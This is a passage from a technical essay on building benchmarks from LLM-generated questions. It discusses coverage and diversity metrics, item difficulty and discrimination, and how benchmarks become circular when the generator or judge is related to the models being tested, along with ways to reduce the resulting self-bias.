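4. A filter removes candidates that don't fit, can't stand alone or have answers the document doesn't support, and the tool keeps one of the rest.

The standard lists for questions allow 32 combinations. One list controls whether a question copies the document's wording. If the document gives the Amazon's "average discharge", the model must either reuse that phrase or ask how much water runs through the river. The *SIGIR 2025 -- LiveRAG Challenge Report* (2025) describes a competition for systems that search documents before answering. Its organisers used DataMorgana to write the unseen test questions, with seven lists for questions and four types of user.

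Filice and colleagues compared DataMorgana with a plain prompt, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet for both. They also measured human questions about the same texts. In the table, self-repetition is the share of questions containing a four-word sequence that also occurs in another question.

| Source text | Questions from | N-gram diversity | Self-repetition | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 papers | Plain prompt | 1.52 | 92.0% | 0.301 |
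| COVID-19 papers | DataMorgana | 2.54 | 37.2% | 0.249 |
| COVID-19 papers | People | 2.48 | 36.5% | 0.182 |
| Wikipedia | Plain prompt | 2.66 | 53.3% | 0.068 |
| Wikipedia | DataMorgana | 3.02 | 14.0% | 0.052 |
| Wikipedia | People | 2.59 | 35.7% | 0.016 |

DataMorgana beat the plain prompt on every measure. Most of the gain came from the lists of question types. Without them, n-gram diversity on the COVID-19 papers fell to 1.78, while removing the user types made little difference. Question length may explain part of the lead, because the comparison matched the number of questions but not the number of words, and DataMorgana is designed to write some short search queries.

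The measures disagree about the human questions about Wikipedia, which are real Google searches. They are the least varied of the three sets by n-gram diversity and easily the most varied by cosine similarity. Technical vocabulary also raises the scores, so a developer who simply maximised them could end up with a test full of jargon. When the researchers simulated only expert users, the questions scored as more varied on every measure than those from simulated non-experts, because specialist terms seldom repeat.

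For factoid items, I'd rely more on a count of how many answers are names, dates, places and numbers, with a target for each. The variety scores still help spot a generator that keeps reusing the same sentence.

### Coverage of the source

K, Khadilkar and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *AURA-QG*, measure coverage of a document directly. Their program splits the text into units, mostly single sentences, and uses a search model to find the unit that best matches each question. Then

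coverage = units matched by at least one question / all units

non-redundancy = 1 − (questions that repeat another question's unit / all questions)

The researchers had Gemini 2.0 Flash write questions either directly or by first listing possible answers and then writing a question for each. Many fine-tuned generators use this answer-first method. The table shows both methods' results for a car manual, with the direct method before the slash.

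| Text given to the model at once | Questions | Coverage | Non-redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A paragraph | 8 / 15 | 92.9% / 94.4% | 64.2% / 56.2% |
| A chapter | 58 / 110 | 53.2% / 74.6% | 88.8% / 76.3% |
| The whole manual | 191 / 463 | 6.2% / 15.1% | 95.1% / 88.5% |

The 191 direct questions about the whole manual hardly repeat each other, but they cover only 6.2% of it. Listing the answers first raised coverage but produced more overlap, since several answers often came from one sentence. It also produced about twice as many questions, which alone would raise coverage.

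Low coverage isn't always a fault, because a benchmark is a sample. Questions on 6% of a manual can represent it well if they come from all parts of it, but not if they all come from the introduction. The overall coverage figure is the same in both cases, so a developer should also report coverage by chapter. Zhang and colleagues found that models spread their questions fairly evenly over a short passage, while the people who wrote HotpotQA favoured the beginning. With a very long document, K and colleagues suspect that the model concentrates on selected parts. Giving the generator one section at a time, as Majurski and Matuszek did, is a simple way to avoid that.

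K and colleagues also asked people to choose between two question sets for each of 24 texts. The preferred set had better coverage in 19 cases but better non-redundancy in only 12, no more than chance. It scored higher in 14 cases on a measure of varied question forms, based on words such as "what" and "when". A set that asked only for dates could still do well on that measure by starting half its questions with "When did" and the other half with "What year did".

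### Several items from one passage

Generators often write several items per passage because passages are limited and items are easy to generate. But items from the same passage are not independent. In a closed-book test, a model may get all five questions about the lighthouse right or all five wrong, depending on whether it has memorised an article about it. The five results therefore carry less information than five results about different subjects.

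Survey statisticians measure this loss with the *design effect*. If each passage has *m* items and *ρ* is the correlation between results on items from the same passage, then

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

effective number of items = number of items / design effect

With 1,000 items, five per passage, and a correlation of 0.1 between items from the same passage, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.4, and the effective number of items is about 714. For a model that scores 80%, the 95% margin of error grows from about 2.5 points to 2.9.

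| Passages | Items per passage | Total items | Effective items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 714 |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 345 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 200 |

Writing five items for each of 200 passages is still much better than writing one for each, but using more passages helps more than writing more items from the same ones. Using more passages also increases variety. Filice and colleagues found more varied wording in 500 questions drawn from 147 documents than in 500 drawn from 20.

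The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, and near-duplicate items would make the true value higher. A developer can calculate the margin of error without knowing the correlation in advance, by computing a model's score on each passage and measuring how much those 200 scores vary. To compare two models, they can do the same with the difference between the models' scores on each passage.

### Difficulty and discrimination

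An item's *difficulty* is usually the share of tested models that answer it correctly, so a higher number means an easier item. *Discrimination* is how well success on the item separates stronger from weaker models. A common measure is the correlation between getting the item right (1) or wrong (0) and the model's score on all the other items. In this invented example, three of five models get each item right:

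| Model's score on the other items | Item A | Item B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Right | Wrong |
| 80% | Right | Wrong |
| 70% | Right | Right |
| 60% | Wrong | Right |
| 50% | Wrong | Right |

Both items have a difficulty of 0.6, but A's discrimination is +0.87 and B's is −0.87. Item B might have a wrong answer key that only the weaker models match. An item that every model gets right doesn't separate them.

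Difficulty is hard to judge by reading the questions. Majurski and Matuszek found that some generators wrote very long questions and that these tended to be easier. GPT-4.1 mini was one of these generators, and all the tested models scored near 100% on its questions. Extra detail can make a question standalone, but the researchers suspect that it also helps a model recall the answer. One question from another generator, Llama 3.3 70B, asks when French naval deployments defended Louisbourg, then adds that the fortress was on Cape Breton Island and that defending it secured the approaches to Quebec.

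But *KNIGHT* (2026), which generates multiple-choice questions, cites studies in which models did worse on longer medical and mathematical questions. Longer questions in those subjects often contain more to work out, whereas extra words in a factoid question are usually clues. Closeness to the source doesn't reliably predict difficulty either. In *LLMs in the Classroom* (2025), an instructor used ChatGPT to write alternatives to 24 quiz and exam questions. Students scored 74% on ChatGPT's questions and 83% on the instructor's, although ChatGPT's were closer to the textbook. The practical way to find an item's difficulty is to have a range of models answer it.

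### Which models write useful items

Zheng and colleagues tested generators in this way in March 2026, in a project called BenchBench (unrelated to the 2024 project of the same name on agreement between benchmarks). They gave the generators summaries of the topics and terms in existing tests, with targets for subject, format and difficulty. The generators wrote 16,669 items, and 14,893 remained after checks for faults such as ambiguity and wrong answer keys.

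Six models wrote items for all nine versions of the test:

| Generator | Items discarded | Mean discrimination | Items with negative discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.5% | 0.301 | 7.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.9% | 0.241 | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 7.8% | 0.213 | 9.5% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash | 12.6% | 0.209 | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.0% | 0.205 | 9.8% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 14.1% | 0.189 | 12.3% |

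Generators that had more items discarded tended to have lower discrimination among their remaining items, with a correlation of about −0.62. Zheng and colleagues suggest that many sets look hard because their questions are ambiguous or have bad answer keys. This is plausible, but the correlation is based on only six models and weakens to −0.15 without GPT-5 mini.

The negative values for single items are uncertain too. Most versions were tested on ten models, so a sound item could easily get a negative value by chance. Two human raters checked 146 items, and at least one of them reported a fatal flaw in only five (3.4%). But the raters agreed so poorly about ambiguity that we can't tell from their ratings how many items were unclear.

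Skill at writing items was only loosely related to skill at answering them, with a rank correlation of about 0.37 among the few models that did both. The index of writing skill rises with discrimination and falls with discarded items and negative discrimination. Results also varied by subject. Qwen3 came last overall, but its items had the highest discrimination in the Chinese computer science test. A developer should therefore try several generators on their own material before choosing one, even if one of them is clearly the best at answering questions.

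These were all prompted models, and 62% of the items were multiple-choice questions with one right answer. The definitions of difficulty and discrimination also apply to factoid items from a fine-tuned generator, but the ranking of generators may not.

### Why hard items contain more errors

When a test becomes too easy, a developer may want to keep only the items that a strong model gets wrong. This concentrates the errors. Suppose that 7.5% of 1,000 keys are wrong, the error rate that Majurski and Matuszek found in their textbook questions. Let a model match 90% of the right keys and 10% of the wrong ones:

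- Of the 925 items with right keys, it misses 92.5.
- Of the 75 items with wrong keys, it misses 67.5.

It misses 160 items in total, and 42% of those have wrong keys. If the developer kept only those 160, a model that answered every question correctly would score 58%, because its answers would not match the wrong keys.

With the earlier symbols, where *e* is the share of wrong keys, *a* the model's accuracy on sound items and *m* the rate at which it reproduces wrong keys,

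share of missed items with wrong keys = *e*(1 − *m*) / [*e*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *a*)]

The problem gets worse as models improve. A model with 80% accuracy on the sound items would miss 185 of them, and 27% of all the items it missed would have wrong keys. At 98% accuracy, it would miss only 18.5 sound items, and 78% of all the items it missed would have wrong keys.

Asking the generator for harder questions may also produce more flawed ones. Zheng and colleagues had their generators label each item from level 1, simple recall, to level 5, long chains of reasoning. The checks removed 4% of the level 1 items and 20% of the level 5 items. They also removed 19% of the items meant to exploit models' weaknesses, compared with 8% of the ordinary ones. Factoid questions need little reasoning, so the increase in removals may be smaller for them, but a generator can still make a question harder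 by making it vague.

Discrimination can help separate hard items from bad ones. If the strongest models get an item right and the others don't, its answer key is probably right. Items that every model misses have no measurable discrimination, so people need to check them against the source. In the example, checking all 160 missed items would leave about 92 hard questions with right keys.

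## What makes a generated benchmark circular

When the generator puts a wrong answer in the key, correct answers are marked wrong and any model that makes the same mistake gets credit. The generator itself and closely related models are the most likely to make that mistake.

An evaluation is *circular* when its questions, answer keys or filtering depend on a tested model or on models related to it. Models are *related* if they share a developer, a base model, training data or a teacher (a model whose outputs they learned from). *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) lists three such relationships: the two are the same model, one was fine-tuned from the other or trained on its outputs, or both belong to the same family, like two sizes of GPT. The paper is about models used as judges, but a question generator can be related to a tested model in the same ways.

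Circularity can also arise by accident. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), a paper on generating questions and answers to grade reports, warns that two parts of an evaluation may happen to use the same model or a similar prompt.

### Three degrees of circularity

How much harm this does depends on which models share the generator's mistakes:

- *The tested model wrote the test.* Its own misreadings are in the answer key, and it gets credit for repeating them.
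- *A related model wrote the test.* The tested model repeats some of the generator's mistakes, though probably fewer.
- *All language models share a blind spot.* Every tested model repeats the mistake, whichever model wrote the item.

When a tested model or a related model writes the test, the ranking can be wrong because some models gain more than others. A mistake that every model makes can leave the ranking unchanged but still make every score wrong. Suppose every model mistakes the year a building was finished for the year it opened, and 5 of the 100 answers in the key contain this mistake. Every model then scores 5 points too high. But if a new model reads those passages correctly, it loses 5 points while the others keep their 5 undeserved points, so it could rank below a model that is almost 10 points worse.

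*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) gives some idea of how common such blind spots are. All 37 models tested missed the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. If the models had guessed among the nine wrong options, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one. The actual share ranged from about that level to 100%, so on some questions all 37 models gave the same wrong answer. A few of these apparent errors may be mistakes in MMLU-Pro's answer key.

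### Three similar problems

*Contamination* means that test questions have leaked into a model's training data. A circular benchmark can be completely new, and keeping it secret doesn't make it less circular. Each problem can also make the other harder to detect. *SILENCER* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared models' relative performance on generated tests and on older human-written ones. Some models seemed to do worse on nearly all the generated tests, probably because they had already seen the human-written questions and so scored too high on them.

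*A judge's preference for its own text* arises during marking. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles and then compare summaries. The models favoured their own by more than the difference in quality could explain, since human raters preferred GPT-4's summaries to Llama 2's only 63% of the time. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, the models favoured those summaries more as they got better at recognising them. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that judges also favour models from their own family.

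A grader's stylistic preferences have little effect when it compares short answers, such as "31 years" with a key of "31 years". But even a fair grader can't correct a mistake in the key. The biases from writing a test and marking it can also add up. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found that models ranked themselves higher on translation when they both wrote and marked the test than when they only wrote it.

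Unlike training a model on its own output, circular evaluation changes only the measurement, not the model. The two are connected because a model trained on another model's outputs becomes related to it.

### The argument in three premises

The case against letting a relative write the test has three premises:

1. The generator decides what the test asks and which answers count as correct.
2. Related models share some of the generator's errors and habits.
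3. Filters and graders that are themselves models don't remove what they share with the generator.

If all three hold, a related model gains score without gaining ability.

Wrong answer keys are the clearest way a benchmark can favour models related to its generator, but correct keys can do so too. Suppose a question asks when Ada Lunn lit the lighthouse and the key is "3 March 1888". An exact-match test gives credit to a model that shares the generator's habit of giving full dates, but marks "1888" wrong.

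### A relative and a stranger

Suppose the answer key to a 100-item test is wrong for ten items, and two models each answer 80% of the other 90 correctly. On the ten miskeyed items, the model related to the generator gives the same wrong answer as the key six times, and the unrelated model does so once.

| | Relative | Stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Credit on 90 sound items | 72 | 72 |
| Credit on 10 items with wrong keys | 6 | 1 |
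| Score | 78 | 73 |

The model related to the generator leads by 5 points because it made more of the generator's mistakes. If the developer corrected the ten wrong answer keys, that model would score at most 76, since it answered at least six of those questions wrongly. The unrelated model could score as much as 81, so the true ranking may be the reverse.

In general, if *e* is the share of wrong keys and *m* the rate at which a model repeats them, two models that do equally well on the sound items differ by

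gap = *e*(*m*_relative − *m*_stranger) = 0.1 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 0.05

In this formula, the gap doesn't depend on the number of items. With 10,000 items it would still be 5 points, but the standard error of each score would fall from about 4 points to 0.4, so the false lead would look much more convincing. When Yuan and colleagues combined tests from several generators in equal parts, going from 50 to 200 items per subject left the bias almost unchanged.

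### A perfect score by construction

Filtering can make a test circular even if the generator is unrelated to every tested model. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 items, and the model used for round-trip filtering matches the answer key on 700 of them. The developer discards the other 300, then tests the filter model on the 700 with the same passages, prompt and marking rule. If the model always gives the same output for the same input, it scores 100%.

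It would do so even if 50 of those 700 keys were wrong and a perfect reader therefore scored only 93%. A closed-book test would remove the guarantee, because the model would no longer see the passages.

*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in testing search engines. BM25 is a standard formula for ranking documents by the words they share with a query. If researchers defined the relevant documents as BM25's top ten results, BM25 would get a perfect score. Researchers would reject such a test, but the same flaw is easier to overlook when a language model takes BM25's place.

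Dietz and colleagues demonstrated this circularity on systems from a 2024 search competition. They re-sorted the systems' results with Umbrela, a tool that uses a language model to judge relevance, and then scored them with Umbrela as well. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1, but only 0.68 to 0.72 when people judged relevance. Umbrela's scores and the human scores differed on which system was better in 18% of pairs, more than twice the rate before re-sorting. The re-sorting also improved the results by human standards, but the circular score exaggerated the gain.

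Filtering can also bias a benchmark against a model. If a developer keeps only the questions that one model gets wrong, that model scores zero when it is tested on them again.

*TimeSeriesExamAgent* (2026) is a less obvious case. It generates questions about data that change over time, and discards question templates that show an "inverted performance gap", presumably those on which a weaker model beats a stronger one. According to the paper, this doesn't affect the ranking of other models. But it builds the expected ranking of the models used for filtering into the test, and may help any model that resembles the stronger one.

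### Does the passage settle the facts?

One objection to the first premise is that the answer to when Lunn lit the lighthouse comes from the passage, not the generator. Majurski and Matuszek argue that a model given a document should reliably write useful questions, but that answering them without the document is much harder. A model whose training included nothing about Harrow Point can write a perfect question from the passage and then score zero without it. Gaps in the generator's memory therefore needn't limit the test.

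This asymmetry also limits what we can conclude from a proof by Yuan and colleagues that self-written keys inflate scores. Let p_i(y) be the probability that model *i* gives answer *y* to a question. If it writes the key and later answers the question independently, the two match with probability Σ p_i(y)². If model *j* writes the key, the probability is Σ p_i(y) p_j(y). For *T* models, let S be the average match rate when each model uses its own keys, and A the average over all pairings of answering model and key writer, including self-pairings. Then

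S − A = (1 / 2*T*²) Σ_i Σ_j Σ_y [p_i(y) − p_j(y)]²

The right-hand side is a sum of squares, so it can't be negative. Suppose one model gives 1887 as the lighthouse's opening year with probability 0.8 and 1888 with probability 0.2, while another gives them with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7. The models match their own keys 68% and 58% of the time, so S is 63%. Each matches the other's key 38% of the time, so A is 50.5%.

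The result holds only on average. A model that splits 60/40 between two answers matches 52% of its own keys, but 60% of the keys from a model that always gives the more likely answer. More importantly, the proof uses the same probabilities for writing the key and answering the question. It therefore doesn't cover a closed-book test, where the generator takes the key from the passage but the tested model answers from memory. It applies better to an open-book test, where both models read the same passage.

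A generator given a passage can still choose which facts to ask about. Xu and colleagues found signs that models choose material they can handle. When Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote texts in Bemba, a Zambian language, together with their English translations, the error score for translating the texts was 2.73, compared with 8.49 when it wrote the texts alone. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 showed the same pattern much more weakly. However, the texts written with translations may have been easier for every model, and a generator given a passage has less freedom to avoid difficult material.

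Finally, the generator can misrepresent the passage or go beyond it. Majurski and Matuszek judged nine of the 120 textbook items they read to be faulty. In their tests of other generators, Phi-4 often invented irrelevant content, and o4-mini sometimes added information from its training data. A related model trained on the same data is more likely to have learned what o4-mini added. Supplying a passage therefore weakens the first premise considerably, especially for closed-book tests of simple facts, but doesn't refute it.

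### Do related models make the same mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) provide the broadest evidence for the second premise in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly, using answers from two public leaderboards.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement when both are wrong | Expected from random guessing |
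|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Most of this agreement is between models with no known relationship. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. On HELM, sharing a developer added only 2.2. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different developers.

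These figures suggest that a typical family advantage is smaller than in the invented example, where the relative repeated wrong keys 50 percentage points more often than the stranger. Adding the two Hugging Face effects gives a difference of about 14 points. If 10% of keys were wrong and both models answered all of those questions wrongly, the relative would lead by 1.4 points, rather than the 5 in the example. This estimate is rough because relatives may also be more likely to get the same questions wrong, which Kim and colleagues' measure leaves out.

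Some pairs of models can be far more alike. When Llama 3.2 90B and Llama 3.1 70B were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time, which makes sense because Llama 3.2 90B is Llama 3.1 70B with vision added. Google's Text Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time when both were wrong, although neither company has announced any connection between them. A developer can't always tell from their names which models are related.

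Kim and colleagues also ran an experiment that resembles a generator writing the answer key. They replaced the correct answers with one model's answers and graded the other models against them. Models less accurate than the one that supplied the answers scored too high, and the inflation was especially large for some related models. More accurate models scored too low. For example, if 80% of the answers in the key are right, a model that answers every question correctly scores only 80%.

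Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity with a formula that allows for chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models with given accuracies would agree if their answers were independent. If two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, they would agree by chance on 0.8 × 0.8 + (0.2 × 0.2)/3, or about 65%, of them. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is about 0.42. The full measure also uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option.

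The researchers then had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models, without an answer key. Qwen 2.5 72B judged 71% of Qwen 2.5 7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, even though Llama had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%). All nine judges tended to give higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. After controlling for accuracy, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65. These correlations don't prove that similarity caused the higher marks.

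Goel and colleagues also found, across 130 models, that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports a similar pattern among newer models choosing the better of two responses. The average correlation between errors was 0.42 for leading models from different companies and 0.40 for Gemini models. If unrelated models share most of the generator's mistakes, models related to the generator will have less of an advantage. Rankings would then be fairer, but every model's score could still be wrong.

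*ProMQA* (2024), a question-answering benchmark about activities such as cooking, found no sign that models did better on questions they had written, which goes against the second premise. This may be because the generators worked from text alone, while the tested models also had visual input. People also verified the items, which should have removed many of the wrong answer keys that a model could benefit from repeating.

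### Does fine-tuning remove the family resemblance?

A generator fine-tuned on human-written questions learns to write like the people who wrote them, so it may lose the writing habits it shares with other models in its family. Nobody appears to have tested this directly. An experiment could fine-tune two base models from different families on the same human questions, have each write a test from the same passages, and check whether each test favours its generator's family. The scores for MultiOCR-QA, which a fine-tuned Llama model wrote, neither show nor rule out an advantage for other Llama models.

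Models have recognisable styles. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to identify which of five chatbots had written a text, and it was right 97.1% of the time. The differences persisted when another model rewrote or translated the texts. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, could distinguish even models trained on exactly the same data. But a recognisable style isn't necessarily an advantage in a test, and a ten-word factoid question has less room for style than the longer texts in such studies.

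*Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* (2024) found that models in the same family write alike, but that fine-tuning can change their style. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) could distinguish fine-tuned versions of one base model. Their result shows that fine-tuning leaves its own stylistic traces, but not whether it removes the base model's.

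The closest evidence on favouritism comes from models used as judges. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compared the standard chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B with versions fine-tuned on one shared set of conversations. Shared training reduced self-preference but did not remove it. The tuned Llama scored 2.1%, compared with 10.5% for the standard version, and the tuned Qwen scored 1.1%, compared with 2.1%. The paper also gives a second pair of scores for the standard models, 6.1% and 7.6%, but the tuned models' scores are lower in either case.

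Fine-tuning can also make two models related. A generator fine-tuned on questions written by GPT-4o would be related to GPT-4o regardless of its base model. Li and colleagues trained copies of Mistral 7B on answers from three larger models, then had the larger models judge these "students". Their leakage score is the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of two judges' win rates for that student. If one judge gives its student a 60% win rate and the other gives it 40%, the excess is 10 points on an average of 50, or 20%. The score was 23.6% for GPT-4o paired with Gemini 1.5 Flash and 16.4% for Llama 3.3 paired with Gemini, but −0.1% for GPT-4o paired with Llama. Training on another model's outputs can therefore have a large effect on judging or none.

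Fine-tuning may change a model's style more than its errors. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges from the same Qwen model with different random seeds. The judges' errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 for judges from different base models. Fine-tuning on SQuAD trains a generator to phrase questions as crowdworkers do, but it may not correct misreadings from the base model. This matters because Yuan and colleagues found that wrong answer keys contributed far more to the bias than style did.

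### Can other models catch the shared mistakes?

A filter from the generator's own family can make the answer keys more accurate but the comparison less fair. In the example with ten wrong keys, if the filter accepts all 90 sound items and the six wrong keys that the relative repeats, and rejects the other four, wrong keys fall from 10% of the test to 6.3%. The relative now gets 78 out of 96, or 81.3%. The stranger repeats 10% of the six remaining wrong keys, so on average it gets 72.6 out of 96, or 75.6%. The stranger now trails by 5.6 points, up from 5 before filtering.

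The natural way to avoid circularity is to divide the work between models from different families, as *DoGMaTiQ* and *TimeSeriesExamAgent* both do. *TimeSeriesExamAgent* also limits its checking model to simple matters, such as whether a question is ambiguous. This stops the checker from imposing its own wrong answers, but the checker also won't catch wrong answers from the generator.

A mixed panel helps only to the extent that its members make different mistakes. Correlated errors reduce a panel's effective size by the design effect, just as correlated items reduce the effective length of a test.

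In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. On the main dataset, the average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39)). The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and deliberately included items that divided them, so some of the models' "errors" were probably reasonable readings. Checking a date against a passage leaves less room for disagreement.

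Stronger judges aren't necessarily more independent. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, each of which chose the better response 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If two judges are each wrong on 8% of items, independent errors would coincide on 0.64% of items. At 7.7 times that rate, they would coincide on about 5%, so the second judge would miss roughly 60% of the first one's mistakes. If that carried over to checking answer keys, a top model from another company would leave most of the generator's mistakes in the test.

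Weaker models can add independence to a panel. The errors of leading models and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07, and adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones raised its effective size from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a second dataset, on response safety, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%.

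Weaker models may be more useful for finding doubtful items than for outvoting stronger models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of multiple-choice questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so a person who checked the disputed questions against the law could correct many of the vote's errors. Mistakes that every model makes would still go unnoticed unless someone also checked a random sample of the undisputed questions.

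## How much models gain on tests they wrote, and what reduces it

Suppose a model scores 80% on a test it wrote and 69% on a test that people wrote. The difference doesn't show that writing the test helped, because the model's test may simply be easier. Yuan and colleagues therefore compare the model with a panel of models that take the same two tests. If the panel averages 64% on the generated test and 60% on the human one, then

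self-bias = 0.80/0.64 − 0.69/0.60 = 1.25 − 1.15 = 0.10

*Self-bias* is the ratio of a model's score to the panel's average on the test the model wrote, minus the same ratio on the human test. A value of zero means writing the test didn't change how the model compares with the panel. In this example, a self-bias of 0.10 equals 6.4 percentage points on the generated test.

Seven models wrote multiple-choice tests from short task descriptions, without passages. Average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the panel averaged 60%, these would be about 6 and 3.5 percentage points.

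As the previous section described, some models had probably been exposed to the human tests. This distorts the individual results but not the average, because the seven generators also made up the panel, so their ratios on the human test must average exactly 1.

### Wrong keys, choice of questions and familiar wording

Yuan and colleagues measured three possible causes of the advantage separately. For each, they changed one part of the test and measured how much the model's relative score rose.

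| Possible cause | Questions | Answer key | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar wording | Human questions in the model's words | Human | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Choice of questions | The model's questions in o3-mini's words | o3-mini's answers | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wrong keys | Human questions | The model's answers | 0.092 | 0.055 |

Wrong answer keys account for 67% of the three effects combined in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. But the effects add up to more than the self-bias they are meant to explain (0.137 against 0.103 in mathematics), so they must overlap. The percentages therefore indicate the effects' order of importance more reliably than their exact shares.

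The figures for choice of questions also depend on OpenAI's o3-mini, which replaced human annotators because the experiment would have needed too many of them. If o3-mini makes the same mistakes as a tested model, those mistakes count as an effect of the model's choice of questions. This is most likely for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI also developed.

Wrong answer keys may have a smaller effect in a real generated test than Yuan and colleagues measured. They had models answer hard questions written by humans, and a model probably gets more of those wrong than questions it wrote itself. When o3-mini checked the answer keys in the generated mathematics tests, it judged 87.7% of them correct.

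### What mixing generators does

Yuan and colleagues tried to remove self-bias in four steps:

1. Each generator sees the topics that all the generators proposed and writes questions from a combined list.
2. A randomly chosen generator rewords each question.
3. All the generators answer the question. The original generator reads their answers and decides whether to change its key.
4. The final test takes items from every generator, with more from those whose tests agree with the combined results.

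The last step starts by giving each generator's test an equal share and calculates every model's average score across the tests. It then measures how closely the scores on each test correlate with those averages. If the correlations for three generators are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, their shares become 37.5%, 37.5% and 25%. The calculation repeats with the new shares until they stop changing.

The table gives the average self-bias after each combination of steps, using one of the two generation methods in the paper.

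| Steps | Mathematics | Language understanding | Commonsense reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.121 | 0.080 | 0.110 |
| Combined topics | 0.118 | 0.075 | 0.106 |
| Rewording | 0.107 | 0.076 | 0.111 |
| Corrected keys | 0.111 | 0.058 | 0.102 |
| All three | 0.100 | 0.052 | 0.093 |
| All three, generators mixed equally | 0.022 | 0.008 | 0.018 |
| All three, generators mixed by agreement | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

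Across both generation methods, the full procedure reduced average self-bias from 0.113 to just under 0.01. The correlation between models' scores on generated and human tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833. The procedure used about 30% more tokens.

Most of the improvement came from mixing the generators rather than from correcting the items. The correction step raised the share of answer keys that o3-mini judged correct from 87.7% to only 89.2%, so about seven in eight of the wrong keys remained.

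Mixing questions from several models reduces self-bias largely by dilution. With three generators, each model writes only a third of the test, so a self-bias of 0.10 should fall to about 0.033. Yuan and colleagues measured 0.031. With seven generators, dilution alone would give 0.014, and they measured 0.008.

This makes the test fairer between the generators, but not necessarily between them and other models. Suppose five unrelated models each write a fifth of a test and gain 10 points on their own items. Each gains 2 points overall, and a sixth model that wrote nothing gains none. If three of the five belong to one family and its members share the whole advantage, each member gains 6 points overall. So the choice of generators matters as much as their number. Three of the seven generators in this experiment were Qwen models or built on one, and two more were versions of GPT-4o.

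A mistake that most of the generators share is harder to remove. Suppose four of five generators treat the year a lighthouse was finished as the year it opened, and the fifth reads the passage correctly. In step 3, four answers contradict the fifth generator's key, so it may replace a right answer with a wrong one. If it keeps the right answer, its items may rank the models differently from the other generators' items, in which case step 4 reduces its items' share.

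The self-bias measure wouldn't reveal the problem. If a shared mistake added 5 points to every model's score on the generated test in the opening example, the model's ratio would be 0.85/0.69, or 1.23. Its self-bias would fall from 0.10 to 0.08 even though every score had become less accurate.

### When the same model also grades the answers

Xu and colleagues measured a larger effect in translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each of Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. All three models translated every text into English, and the model that wrote each text graded its translations. The table gives each translator's average rank, where 1 is best.

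| Translator | Gemini's test | GPT's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

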